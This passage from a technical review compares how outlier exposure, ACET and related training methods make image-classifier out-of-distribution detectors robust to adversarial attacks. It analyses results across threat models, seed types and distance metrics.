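For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the benefit of OE on photographs is gone. An adversarial AUC of 0.037 means that an attacked house number gets higher confidence than a random CIFAR-10 photograph about 96% of the time. On CIFAR-100 and house numbers, OE scores lower than normal training.

OE gives no useful protection here, but its lower adversarial AUC (0.110 against 0.130) doesn't show that it makes a network easier to attack. An adversarial AUC also depends on the confidence of the in-distribution images. A normally trained network gives many of its own test images close to 100% confidence, so an attacked image at nearly 100% does not outrank all of them. OE with contaminated outliers lowers in-distribution confidence a little, so an attacked image with the same confidence outranks more of them.

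CEDA holds up better than OE on every set of attacked photographs in the table, though the CIFAR-10 classifier still scores far below chance on CIFAR-100 and house numbers. Bitterwolf and colleagues call the difference between the two losses typically minor, which is true on unaltered photographs. On attacked house numbers, however, CEDA scores 0.257 and OE scores 0.037. They give one value per method, so some of the difference may be random variation, but its direction is consistent.

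Unlike for CIFAR-10, training with photographs as outliers raises the adversarial AUC of the house-number and digit classifiers well above that of normal training, even though the attack radii are three and thirty times as large, respectively. This is probably because, as suggested for CEDA on MNIST, digits differ from photographs in coarse ways that small changes to each pixel cannot remove. Telling CIFAR-10 dogs from everything else in Tiny Images requires much finer cues. Whether natural outliers give any robustness therefore depends heavily on what the classifier was trained to recognise.

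Attacks that start from noise can also defeat OE. Meinke and Hein attacked 200 uniform noise images for each of five classifiers, and every attack on OE succeeded, raising confidence above the median for in-distribution images. For CIFAR-10, the adversarial AUC was 0.000, compared with 0.757 for uniform noise in the table. The table's attack stayed within an l∞ ball of radius 0.01, whereas Meinke and Hein used a differently shaped region and set its size for each starting image according to what their own method could guarantee.

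### Why low confidence at one point leaves its surroundings free

For example, the OE network of Bitterwolf and colleagues gave a CIFAR-100 picture of a chimpanzee a confidence of 15%, close to the minimum of 10%. Within a radius of 0.01, the attack found a version that looks the same to a person but that the network labels a dog with 100% confidence.

The OE loss doesn't prevent this because, like the CEDA loss, it depends only on the outlier itself and not on the images around it. If the other nine classes have equal scores, the top score is 0.46 above them at 15% confidence and about 7.5 above them at 99.5%. If the scores are also linear near the chimpanzee image, an attacker who shifts each of the 3,072 values by 0.01 needs an average slope of 7.0/(3,072 × 0.01), or about 0.23 per value, to widen the gap by 7.0.

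Using more outliers does not solve the problem. Bitterwolf and his co-authors used 50 million, most of which appeared once in training. But two different photographs nearly always differ by more than 0.01 in at least one of their 3,072 values, so the ball around one outlier practically never contains another.

Adding random noise to the training photographs would not help much either. If each value moved up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the lead of the top score would typically change by 0.01 × 0.23 × √3,072, or about 0.13. An attacker who chooses the sign of each change can shift the lead by 7.0 with changes of the same size. A network can therefore report low confidence on photographs and on slightly noisy copies of them, even if every photograph has a neighbour that gets high confidence. To rule out such neighbours, training has to search the ball for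 them, as ACET does, or bound the confidence over the whole ball.

### Substitutes for Tiny Images

MIT withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images in 2020, after researchers found racist and misogynistic slurs among its labels and offensive pictures under them. The creators asked others to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. The images were too small and too numerous to check by hand, which is also why nobody had fully removed the CIFAR classes from the outliers.

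Most of the natural images used in place of noise come from ImageNet. For CIFAR classifiers, researchers now often use Tiny ImageNet or TIN-597, a set of small ImageNet photographs whose categories do not overlap with CIFAR or with the standard OOD test sets. For classifiers trained on part of ImageNet, researchers use images from some of the remaining classes. The table shows the average AUC on unaltered images in two papers from 2026. "Near" inputs resemble the in-distribution classes, and "far" inputs differ from them more.

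| Classifier | Training outliers | OOD inputs | Normal training | OE | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | Scenes and textures | 0.906 | 0.975 | Shen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | Near | 0.880 | 0.948 | *AOE* |
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | Far | 0.907 | 0.960 | *AOE* |
| CIFAR-100 | TIN-597 | Near | 0.803 | 0.883 | *AOE* |
| CIFAR-100 | TIN-597 | Far | 0.778 | 0.814 | *AOE* |
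| 200 ImageNet classes | The other 800 | Near | 0.833 | 0.845 | *AOE* |
| 200 ImageNet classes | The other 800 | Far | 0.901 | 0.882 | *AOE* |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | ImageNet-21K-P | Nature, scenes and textures | 0.767 | 0.816 | Shen and colleagues |

On CIFAR, the substitutes work well. For CIFAR-100, the AUC rises by 0.080 on near inputs and 0.036 on far ones. Some of the gain on near inputs may again come from a common source, because TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near test sets in *AOE*, both consist of ImageNet photographs.

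On larger images the benefit is smaller and less certain. With 200 ImageNet classes, OE adds 0.012 on near inputs but loses 0.019 on far ones, although the FPR at 95% TPR on far inputs hardly changes (35.4% before, 35.2% after). The method in *AOE* keeps the same 800 outlier classes but softens the uniform target. It reaches 0.892 on far inputs, still below normal training, so the target is unlikely to be the whole problem. Perhaps the network learns fine distinctions between objects from outliers so similar to the in-distribution data, but little about inputs such as textures.

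The gain for all 1,000 ImageNet classes is also hard to attribute to the outliers. Shen and colleagues compared an existing network with one trained for four more epochs with OE, and the extra training also raised accuracy from 68.7% to 75.9%. A more accurate classifier may detect more OOD inputs even without training on outliers. In the same comparison, Mahalanobis++, a detector that measures distances between a network's internal features and needs no outliers, had an AUC of 0.881, against 0.816 for OE.

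These comparisons all use images that no attacker has altered, so they update the results for OE's ordinary performance but don't show whether any substitute would do better than Tiny Images under attack.

### The cost on shifted images

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) are more critical of OE in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained three CIFAR-10 classifiers with TIN-597 outliers and three without, using a loss weight of 0.5 as in the original experiments. OE improved the detection of most unfamiliar image sets, but not of MNIST digits. They attribute this to how little the digits resemble natural images. White strokes on black are rare in both TIN-597 and CIFAR-10, so the training data provide little information about what the confidence should be on such images.

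A classifier with an extra class for outliers, instead of a uniform target, showed the same dependence on similarity. Its two ordinary classes were keyboards and porcupines, and its training outliers were cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Their more important finding concerns covariate shift, a change in how images look that leaves the correct label the same. For example, a classifier should still label a blurred frog as a frog. Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C, which applies fifteen kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and noise, to CIFAR-10 test images, and on photographs of the same kinds of object from the STL-10 and CINIC-10 collections. OE lowered accuracy on these shifted images by more than 10%. Li and colleagues, who did not test attacks in these experiments, argue that training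 a network to be uncertain on a broad range of images makes it generalise less well.

They also report a significant loss of accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but two other papers found only small losses. With the same architecture and outliers, *AOE* measured a fall from 95.1% to 94.6%, and Shen and colleagues found a similarly small one with Tiny ImageNet. Neither paper's main comparisons measure the loss on shifted images.

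In theory, OE should not reduce accuracy. Meinke and Hein point out that mixing the class probabilities with a uniform distribution lowers confidence but leaves the order of the classes unchanged. However, mixing also brings the probabilities closer together, so small errors can change their order. Suppose a blurred picture would be a frog with probability 0.9 and a cat with probability 0.1 if it were in-distribution, but such pictures are so much more common among the outliers that p(in|x) is only 0.02. The ideal output is then 0.116 for frog and 0.100 for cat, and a network that is off by 0.02 can easily rank cat above frog.

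The choice of outliers probably makes this worse. The outliers in TIN-597 are shrunken ImageNet photographs, and so are all of STL-10 and much of CINIC-10. A network that has learned to treat the look of ImageNet as a sign of an outlier will be uncertain about an ImageNet frog because of the picture's style instead of its subject. This cannot explain the loss on CIFAR-10-C, whose images come from CIFAR-10 itself. Corruption may make those images look less like the clean training images and more like something in a broad collection of outliers.

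## Do noise or natural-image seeds give more robustness under adversarial training?

Outlier exposure leaves images close to each photograph vulnerable to attack. ACET can fix this by attacking every outlier during training, starting either from noise, as in the original version, or from photographs. Meinke and Hein trained networks with each kind of seed, then attacked them all in the same way, always starting from noise. The networks trained on photographs were still far more robust. But the two kinds of training may have differed in more than their seeds, which makes this result much harder to interpret.

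### Two versions of ACET, one test

The main version of ACET in this comparison takes its seeds from 80 Million Tiny Images, the same photographs that Meinke and Hein used for OE. Their second version, ACET2, uses uniform noise as seeds. They trained each version on five datasets: MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and FashionMNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing.

Both versions were then put through the test in which every attack on OE had succeeded. It used 200 uniform noise images per dataset, each attacked within a large ellipsoid whose size came from a guarantee for Meinke and Hein's method. The attack was PGD with 500 steps from each of 50 random starting points. It made the next step 10% longer whenever a step raised the confidence, and otherwise undid the step and halved the length.

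An attack succeeds if it finds an image with higher confidence than the network's median confidence on in-distribution test images.

| Classifier | Attack success, ACET (photographs) | Attack success, ACET2 (noise) | Adversarial AUC, ACET | Adversarial AUC, ACET2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 3.0% | 95.5% | 0.965 | 0.054 |
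| CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 64.5% | 0.999 | 0.359 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.5% | 96.5% | 0.958 | 0.146 |

On house numbers, the attack fooled ACET2 when started from 191 of the 200 seeds, and ACET when started from six. Accuracy doesn't explain the gap, because the two versions' test errors are within one percentage point of each other on every dataset. On house numbers, ACET2's error is slightly lower (3.0% against 3.2%).

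The attacks on ACET2 seem to have either completely failed or completely succeeded. On CIFAR-10, 35.5% failed. If every failed attack ended with lower confidence than all the test images, and every successful one with higher confidence, the adversarial AUC would be 0.355, close to the actual 0.359. This resembles the 2019 results for CIFAR-100, where an attack on noise either reached full confidence or made no progress.

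The two easy datasets don't show which seeds are better, since neither version failed on them. The zero for ACET on MNIST is less reliable than it looks. In another set of results that Meinke and Hein report for ACET with tiny-image seeds, the same kind of attack fooled the MNIST network from 90.5% of the seeds, and the adversarial AUC was 0.283.

### Why the noise-trained network lost on noise

ACET2 was trained throughout on attacks that start from noise, as the test attacks do. Meinke and Hein reasoned that noise seeds should help in this test, and they call the outcome counter-intuitive at first sight. ACET2 did learn to recognize unaltered noise, since it separates uniform noise from in-distribution images with an AUC of 1.000 on all five datasets.

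Their explanation is that ACET2's training attack stayed within l∞ balls of radius 0.3, which overlap little with the large ellipsoids used in the test. Most of the images that the test attack could reach were therefore unlike any that ACET2 had trained on.

The 2019 results support this. When Hein and colleagues attacked their noise-trained ACET networks inside the l∞ ball used in training, the adversarial AUC was at least 0.998 on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the three datasets on which ACET2 failed in the ellipsoid. The noise and the networks differed between the two tests, but the change from the ball to the ellipsoid is the most likely reason for such a large drop in AUC.

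The overlap explanation accounts for ACET2's failure but not for ACET's success. If ACET also trained within 0.3 of its seeds, its training balls would not have contained the noise seeds or the ellipsoids around them, because a uniform noise image practically never lies that close to a given photograph. If overlap were all that mattered, ACET should then have failed too. Either its training attack searched a different region, or a network trained on attacked photographs learns something that carries over to images far from any of them.

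Robustness can carry over to some extent to images far from the training seeds, even when those seeds are noise. Hein and colleagues also attacked in-distribution test images, within a radius of 0.1 for the colour datasets, and measured how well confidence separated the attacked images from the unaltered ones. For house numbers, the AUC was 0.004 after normal training, 0.009 after CEDA and 0.778 after ACET with noise seeds. For CIFAR-10, it was 0.034, 0.014 and 0.512. The last figure is only about chance level, but it is still a large change for images nowhere near the training noise, so a lack of overlap between training and test regions does not by itself predict failure.

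### Detection without an attack

Meinke and Hein also tested both versions on unaltered images. Each cell in the table gives the AUC for ACET with photographs as seeds, followed by the AUC for ACET2.

| OOD inputs | SVHN classifier | CIFAR-10 classifier | CIFAR-100 classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | – | 0.937 / 0.828 | 0.739 / 0.846 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.952 / 0.942 | – | 0.772 / 0.770 |
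| CIFAR-100 | 0.948 / 0.937 | 0.869 / 0.853 | – |
| LSUN classrooms | 0.971 / 0.961 | 0.912 / 0.885 | 0.780 / 0.800 |
| ImageNet, reduced | 0.973 / 0.956 | 0.865 / 0.848 | 0.795 / 0.794 |
| Shuffled and blurred images | 0.952 / 0.952 | 0.948 / 0.912 | 0.629 / 0.663 |
| Uniform noise | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |

They conclude that tiny images improve ACET's detection of OOD inputs, which they find unsurprising because photographs are more realistic outliers than noise. The improvement holds for the first two classifiers, where photographs do better than noise on every photographic test set, usually by one to three points and by eleven when a CIFAR-10 classifier has to detect house numbers.

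The pattern does not hold on CIFAR-100. Noise seeds beat photographs by almost eleven points on house numbers and by smaller margins on the classrooms and the blurred images, and the two kinds of seed nearly tie on the other two photographic sets. Meinke and Hein do not comment on this difference. It may be partly because training around photographs did harm here. The CIFAR-100 network trained with ACET on photographs had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.594 on house numbers and 0.259 on the blurred images, compared with 0.674 and 0.510 for a normally trained network. Since there was only one network per version, either of the two large gaps on house numbers could also be due to chance in training.

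Both versions do badly on unaltered photographs compared with OE. OE used the same tiny images without attacking them and gave the CIFAR-10 classifier an AUC of 0.953 on CIFAR-100. ACET reaches 0.869, about the same as normal training. The house-number classifier also scores lower with ACET, between 0.948 and 0.973 on the four photographic sets, compared with 1.000 on all four with OE. Attacking the photographs during training thus removed most of their benefit for ordinary detection.

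The row for shuffled and blurred images also shows that ACET2 differs slightly from the original ACET, although Meinke and Hein call the two similar. The 2019 networks, which were trained on shuffled and blurred noise, detected such images perfectly. With CIFAR-10, ACET2 scores 0.912 on them, below the 0.947 of a normally trained network, so it was almost certainly trained on raw static. The type of noise may also affect how well a classifier detects photographs. In 2019, ACET with blurred noise raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's AUC on house numbers from 0.850 to 0.981. In Meinke and Hein's experiments, ACET2 reaches 0.828 and normal training reaches 0.933. The comparison is therefore between training on photographs and training on a rather poor kind of noise, and photographs might have a smaller lead over blurred noise.

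### Seed and attack may both have changed

We can attribute the difference in robustness to the seeds only if we know that both versions were trained against the same attack. Meinke and Hein say that ACET2 used an l∞ ball of radius 0.3, but they give neither the norm nor the radius for ACET with photographs. They do say that its attack starts at the photograph, takes 40 steps that each follow the sign of the gradient, and halves the step size whenever a step doesn't help.

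This description fits two different experiments. Steps that follow the sign of the gradient change every pixel value by the same amount, which is typical of attacks in an l∞ ball. If ACET used the same ball as ACET2, the two versions differ mainly in their seeds, and the result is evidence that photographs are better seeds, at least in this test. But Meinke and Hein present the l∞ ball, along with the noise, as something that Hein and colleagues did differently, which suggests that ACET was trained with some other region. If that region resembled the test ellipsoids, ACET was trained on attacks like those in the test and ACET2 was not, and the seeds may have had little effect on the outcome.

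Four networks would be enough to separate the two factors, one for each combination of seed and training region. For CIFAR-10, the known success rates fit into this design as follows:

| | Trained in an l∞ ball | Trained in an ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|
| Noise seeds | 64.5% (ACET2) | unknown |
| Photograph seeds | 0.0% if ACET used this region | 0.0% if ACET used this region |

If almost no attacks succeeded against the missing network, trained on noise in an ellipsoid, then training in the right region would be enough, and noise would work as well as photographs. If it instead failed about as often as ACET2, while photographs worked in both regions, the robustness would come from the choice of seeds. A third possibility is that only photographs combined with an ellipsoid work, in which case the effect of each factor depends on the other.

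The design only works if the four networks share everything else, including the architecture, the loss, the number of attack steps and the rule for the step size. Each combination also needs several training runs. The test must include attacks in both regions and from both kinds of seed, just as the training does. Meinke and Hein chose uniform noise for their test because it is obviously OOD for every classifier, but an attacker can also start from a photograph. They also tested only in the ellipsoid, where ACET2 had not been trained, and ACET2 might well have won in the l∞ ball.

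The radius is harder to balance, because a radius that is safe for one kind of seed may be too large for another. A shift of up to 0.3 in every pixel value is safe around noise, but around a photograph of a van it may produce an image that a CIFAR-10 classifier should call a truck. A network trained on photographs may therefore need a much smaller radius than one trained on noise, and a comparison at a single radius would favour one of them. A fairer comparison would train both at several radii and measure their robustness at equal accuracy and equal detection rates on unaltered images.

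### Photographs as seeds at smaller radii

In 2020, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained ACET with the same radius they used in their test attacks on each dataset, which was only 0.01 for CIFAR-10. They found that tiny images worked much better as seeds than the original method's smoothed noise, and that replacing the CEDA loss with the OE loss also helped. They give no figures for either change alone, and the ACET networks in their published comparison use both, so the comparison includes none with noise seeds.

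The figures show how well photographs can work as seeds when the training and test attacks have the same norm and radius. The test is the one described earlier for OE, with Auto-PGD and transferred attacks.

| Classifier and radius | OOD inputs | ACET, before → after attack | OE, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | CIFAR-100 | 0.907 → 0.745 | 0.110 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | House numbers | 0.966 → 0.880 | 0.037 |
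| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | LSUN classrooms | 0.983 → 0.912 | 0.200 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | Uniform noise | 0.997 → 0.989 | 0.757 |
| House numbers, 0.03 | CIFAR-100 | 1.000 → 0.994 | 0.602 |
| House numbers, 0.03 | LSUN classrooms | 1.000 → 0.998 | 0.773 |
| House numbers, 0.03 | Uniform noise | 0.999 → 0.963 | 0.982 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Clothing | 1.000 → 0.984 | 0.768 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Handwritten letters | 0.959 → 0.615 | 0.509 |

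Adding the attack to training raises the CIFAR-10 classifier's adversarial AUC on house numbers from 0.037 to 0.880, with the photographs and outlier loss unchanged. None of the test sets were used in training, so the protection extends to photographs from other sources. It also extends to noise, which was not in the CIFAR-10 network's training data. The exception is the house-number classifier on attacked noise, where ACET scores slightly below OE. This is the only hint in these results that training on photographs protects less well against noise than against other photographs.

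On CIFAR-10, ACET with the small radius also kept most of the benefit of training on photographs when the test images were unaltered. On CIFAR-100 images, it kept about four fifths of OE's gain in AUC over normal training, whereas in Meinke and Hein's experiment it kept almost none. The difference in radius is an obvious possible explanation, but the networks and the loss also differed.

ACET's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.3%, only slightly below OE's 90.7%, but its mean confidence on the test images was much lower, at 0.718 compared with 0.851 for OE and 0.951 for normal training. One would expect this if some of the seeds showed dogs and trucks, because the attack pushes such seeds further towards the classes the network is supposed to recognise.

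Nearly the same method failed in 2022, when Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, retrained ACET with OpenImages photographs as seeds and again used a radius of 0.01. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had an AUC of 0.993 on unaltered house numbers. Under attack, its AUC was 0.046 on house numbers, 0.040 on CIFAR-100 and 0.037 on the classrooms, hardly better than OE. On attacked smooth noise it was 0.402. A CIFAR-100 classifier trained the same way did worse, with AUCs under attack of 0.128 on the noise and at most 0.026 on photographs.

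Several things had changed since 2020, including the photographs, architecture and code. The test was also tougher, because it added attacks from more starting points and a search that needs no gradients. But the 2020 test was already strong, so the tougher attack alone probably doesn't explain the drop from 0.880 to 0.046. Meinke and colleagues report that ACET training is inconsistent and sometimes produces almost no robustness. They rule out their own retraining as the cause of the poor results, because ACET networks trained by another group did even worse in their tests.

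With photographs as seeds and a radius of 0.01, the adversarial AUC of a CIFAR-10 classifier on house numbers has ranged from 0.046 to 0.880. That range is wider than the difference between ACET (0.999) and ACET2 (0.359) on CIFAR-10. Such variation is a problem for any comparison of seeds based on single runs.

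## How can results under different threat models be compared?

The attacks on ACET so far have searched within 0.3 of a noise image, within 0.01 of a photograph, and inside large ellipsoids around noise. Their results cannot be combined into one ranking because the threat models differed. A threat model specifies which inputs the attacker may alter, which seeds the search starts from, which changes are permitted, and what the attacker wants and knows. A comparison also has to account for how success was measured. Any of these can change a result completely. For example, within the same radius of 0.01, OE withstood attacks that started from noise far better than attacks that started from photographs.

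Some results carry over between threat models. If test B permits every image that test A permits, plus others, and the tests are otherwise identical, then any attack that succeeds in A also succeeds in B, and any confidence bound proved for B also holds in A. An adversarial AUC measured at radius 0.01 is therefore an upper limit on the true worst-case AUC at 0.03, and a guaranteed AUC at 0.03 is a lower limit on the worst-case AUC at 0.01. A failed attack carries over in neither direction because it doesn't prove that every attack would fail.

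### From pixel changes to Euclidean distance

This rule applies only when one set of permitted images lies inside the other. That is easy to check for two l∞ balls around the same seed, but it takes some geometry when the papers use different distance metrics.

If an attacker shifts all 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image by r, the Euclidean distance from the seed is the square root of 3,072 · r², or about 55.4r. The attacker can always do this for the radii below, because every value between 0 and 1 can shift by at least 0.5 in one direction without leaving that range.

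| l∞ radius | Brightness steps (of 255) | Largest Euclidean change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.55 | 0.55 |
| 8/255, or 0.031 | 8 | 1.74 |
| 0.3 | 76.5 | 16.6 |

Two independent uniform noise images are typically about 22.6 apart in l2 distance, so an attack with an l∞ radius of 0.3 can move an image almost three quarters of that distance.

For CIFAR-10 images, a Euclidean ball of radius 0.55 contains the whole l∞ ball of radius 0.01, but it also contains images in which a single value has changed by 0.55. The largest Euclidean ball that fits inside the l∞ ball has a radius of 0.01. A Euclidean guarantee therefore has to hold up to radius 0.55 to imply the l∞ guarantee, which in turn implies a Euclidean guarantee only up to radius 0.01. The ratio between these two Euclidean radii, 55, grows with image size. It is 28 for MNIST and 388 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, so the same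 l∞ radius permits a much larger Euclidean change on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

Some attacks don't fit either kind of ball well. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) includes an attack that can change the pixels in an 8 × 8 square of a CIFAR image by any amount but leaves the other 94% of the image untouched. Robustness within an l∞ radius of 8/255 is little evidence of robustness to such a patch.

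### The Mahalanobis distance

Euclidean distance treats all directions alike, but photographs vary much more in some directions than in others. The brightness of a whole patch varies a lot between photographs, for example, while the difference between neighbouring pixels varies little. The Mahalanobis distance measures a change relative to this spread. It uses the covariance matrix C of the training images. The eigenvectors u₁ to u_d of C are directions in which the data vary without correlation, and the eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_d are the variances along them:

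d_M(x, y) = √( (u₁ · (x − y))²/λ₁ + … + (u_d · (x − y))²/λ_d )

If two neighbouring pixels each have a standard deviation of 0.25 and their correlation is 0.95, the variance is 0.122 in the direction that brightens both and 0.0031 in the direction that brightens one and darkens the other. Brightening both by 0.1 gives a Mahalanobis distance of 0.41. Brightening one and darkening the other by 0.1 gives 2.53, although the two changes have the same l∞ and Euclidean size. A Mahalanobis ball therefore allows large smooth changes but only a little pixel-level noise.

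A ball of radius R extends R√λ_i from its centre in direction u_i, which makes it an ellipsoid. Meinke and Hein chose this shape because Euclidean distance is a poor measure of how different two images are. They raised every eigenvalue below one millionth of the largest to that threshold, so the longest axis is at most 1,000 times the shortest. Their attack takes steps in rescaled coordinates, where the ellipsoid is a ball, then converts back to pixels and brings each value into the valid range. It ends with ten rounds of alternating projections to find an image that lies inside the ellipsoid and has valid pixel values. Because the ellipsoids were large, Meinke and Hein also checked them for training and test images, for which high confidence would be correct, and found none.

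### Converting a guarantee

A guarantee for a Mahalanobis ball also covers an l∞ ball if the l∞ ball fits inside. A sufficient radius follows in three steps:

1. Every image in an l∞ ball of radius r is within a Euclidean distance of r√d of the seed, where d is the number of values.
2. A change of Euclidean length D has the largest Mahalanobis distance when it points in the direction of least variance. The distance is then D/√λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of C.
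3. The l∞ ball therefore fits in a Mahalanobis ball of radius R = r√(d/λ_min).

For the two pixels with r = 0.1, this gives 0.1 × √(2/0.0031), or 2.53, which is exactly the distance of the change that brightens one pixel and darkens the other.

Bitterwolf and colleagues made the same conversion in 2020 but wrote the radius as r√(dλ₁), describing λ₁ as the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. With that definition, the radius for the two pixels is 0.05, which is too small even for the change that brightens both. The formula is correct if λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the inverse matrix, which equals 1/λ_min. They almost certainly meant this, because they add that λ₁ is large when the covariance matrix is ill-conditioned (its eigenvalues differ enormously).

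The converted guarantee can easily be empty. Two photographs drawn at random from the training distribution have a typical Mahalanobis distance of at most √(2d), or 78 for CIFAR-sized images. If the training data have a standard deviation of 0.007 in their direction of least variance, a Mahalanobis ball needs a radius of 0.55/0.007, also about 78, to cover an l∞ ball of radius 0.01. If an unfamiliar photograph is no further from the training photographs than they are from one another, a Mahalanobis ball of that radius around it would contain many of them. A useful classifier cannot have low confidence on all of those, so no useful bound can exist. For an l∞ radius of 0.3, the required Mahalanobis radius is thirty times as large.

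Noise lies much further from photographs in this metric because it varies as much in the thin directions as in the others. Even for noise, though, the conversion failed in practice. When Bitterwolf and colleagues converted the guarantees of Meinke and Hein's method to l∞ balls of radius 0.3 for MNIST and 0.01 for CIFAR-10, the upper bounds on confidence for noise exceeded the highest confidence on any in-distribution test image. They attribute this to the mismatch between the threat models, not to the method, which had guaranteed low confidence within its own ellipsoids.

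An l∞ guarantee also implies almost nothing about the smooth changes that a large Mahalanobis ball permits. A Mahalanobis ball of radius R allows a single pixel value to change by up to R times that value's standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, the ball fits inside an l∞ ball of radius 0.01 only if R is at most 0.04, a tiny fraction of the typical distance between two photographs. Meinke and Hein attribute the failure of ACET2, which was trained in an l∞ ball, to the same mismatch.

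### Four tests of the same networks

Since conversion loses so much, it is more informative to run the same network through several threat models. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, did this with four kinds of OOD input:

- **Natural:** the image is unaltered.
- **Corrupted:** the attacker tries 75 versions of the image, made with 15 kinds of corruption such as blur and noise at five strengths each, and keeps the one that looks most in-distribution to the detector. This requires only the detector's output.
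- **l∞-attacked:** PGD with full access to the network takes 40 steps within a radius of 8/255.
- **Jointly attacked:** the attacker picks the best corruption and then runs the l∞ attack on the corrupted image.

Each cell in the table gives the FPR at 95% TPR, followed by the AUC, for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Both figures are averages over six test datasets: house numbers, textures and four sets of scene photographs.

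| Method and training outliers | Natural | Corrupted | l∞-attacked | Jointly attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE, Tiny Images | 3.66% / 0.988 | 56.25% / 0.907 | 99.94% / 0.003 | 99.99% / 0.002 |
| ACET, Tiny Images | 12.28% / 0.977 | 66.93% / 0.884 | 74.45% / 0.781 | 96.88% / 0.537 |
| OE, ImageNet crops | 9.70% / 0.984 | 49.84% / 0.918 | 91.30% / 0.439 | 98.82% / 0.311 |
| ACET, ImageNet crops | 10.72% / 0.980 | 53.85% / 0.902 | 17.10% / 0.960 | 55.21% / 0.898 |

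With Tiny Images as outliers, OE does better than ACET on natural and corrupted inputs but much worse once the attacker can use gradients, so any claim that one is more robust has to name the attack. Training against l∞ attacks did not make ACET more robust to corruptions, many of which change pixels by far more than 8/255.

The tests also have no fixed order of difficulty. For ACET trained on ImageNet crops, the FPR is 54% under the 75 corruptions and 17% under the gradient attack. Even the joint attack is not strictly harder than the l∞ attack, because all 75 corruptions change the image. For one variant of Chen and colleagues' own method, the AUC was 0.686 under the l∞ attack and 0.726 under the joint attack.

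In the lower half of the table, replacing Tiny Images with ImageNet crops reduces ACET's FPR from 74% to 17% under the same l∞ attack. The crops are 32 × 32 pieces of 64 × 64 photographs, so they seldom show a complete dog or truck, and Chen and colleagues report far fewer near-duplicates of the CIFAR images among them. This fits the earlier suspicion that ACET does worse when its seeds show the classes it is supposed to recognise. However, Chen and colleagues trained each network only once, and changing the network can also matter a lot, since ACET's FPR with Tiny Images was 40% on a WideResNet instead of a DenseNet.

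The ACET figures are also probably too favourable. The detector accepts an input if its confidence is high, but the attack on OE and ACET maximised the OE loss instead of the confidence. These goals differ because the OE loss also rises when the probability of a single class nears zero. Rerunning the attack under the same threat model with more effort (100 steps and five random restarts) raised the FPR of the ACET network trained on Tiny Images only slightly, from 74% to 77%, but raised that of its CIFAR-100 counterpart from 76% to 87%.

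### Attacks on in-distribution images

None of the four tests attacks in-distribution images. An attacker might instead lower the classifier's confidence on those images, so that it rejects ones it should label. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) considers attacks on both in-distribution images and outliers, and proposes ALOE, which trains on attacked versions of both.

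Altering both kinds of input makes the attacker's job much easier. Suppose a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.90 to a photograph and 0.50 to a house number, and an attack can move either by 0.25. Only raising the house number to 0.75 or only lowering the photograph to 0.65 leaves the photograph with the higher confidence, but doing both gives the house number the higher confidence.

In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) measured the effect with a radius of 8/255. The table shows average AUCs over eight OOD collections for detectors trained on CIFAR-10. The first three detectors use confidence. ATD, the paper's proposed method, trains a separate network to tell in-distribution images from outliers.

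| Detector | No attack | In-distribution attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Adversarially trained classifier, no outliers | 0.735 | 0.462 | 0.442 | 0.174 |
| ALOE | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

ALOE's original paper reported an AUC improvement of 58.4% on CIFAR-10, but according to Azizmalayeri and colleagues it used a radius of only 1/255. They retrained ALOE for a radius of 8/255, and it still scored well below chance when both in-distribution and OOD inputs were attacked. This doesn't refute the original result, but it shows that a result at 1/255 implies little about robustness at 8/255. Robustness to attacks on one kind of input also doesn't imply robustness to attacks on the other. ATOM, which attacks only the outliers during training, had an AUC of 0.447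 when the attack altered the OOD inputs and 0.156 when it altered the in-distribution images.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the existing detectors with 10 steps and their own method, ATD, with 100. The stronger attack puts ATD at a disadvantage, so its lead is credible, but the existing detectors might score even lower under 100 steps.

The direction of the attack matters for undefended networks as well. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) attacked normally trained CIFAR-10 classifiers whose confidence served as the OOD detector. At 2/255, the AUC was 0.684 when they lowered the confidence of in-distribution images and 0.578 when they raised that of OOD inputs. At 8/255, it was 0.279 and 0.038, respectively. A paper that reports only "AUC at 8/255" could be referring to either attack.

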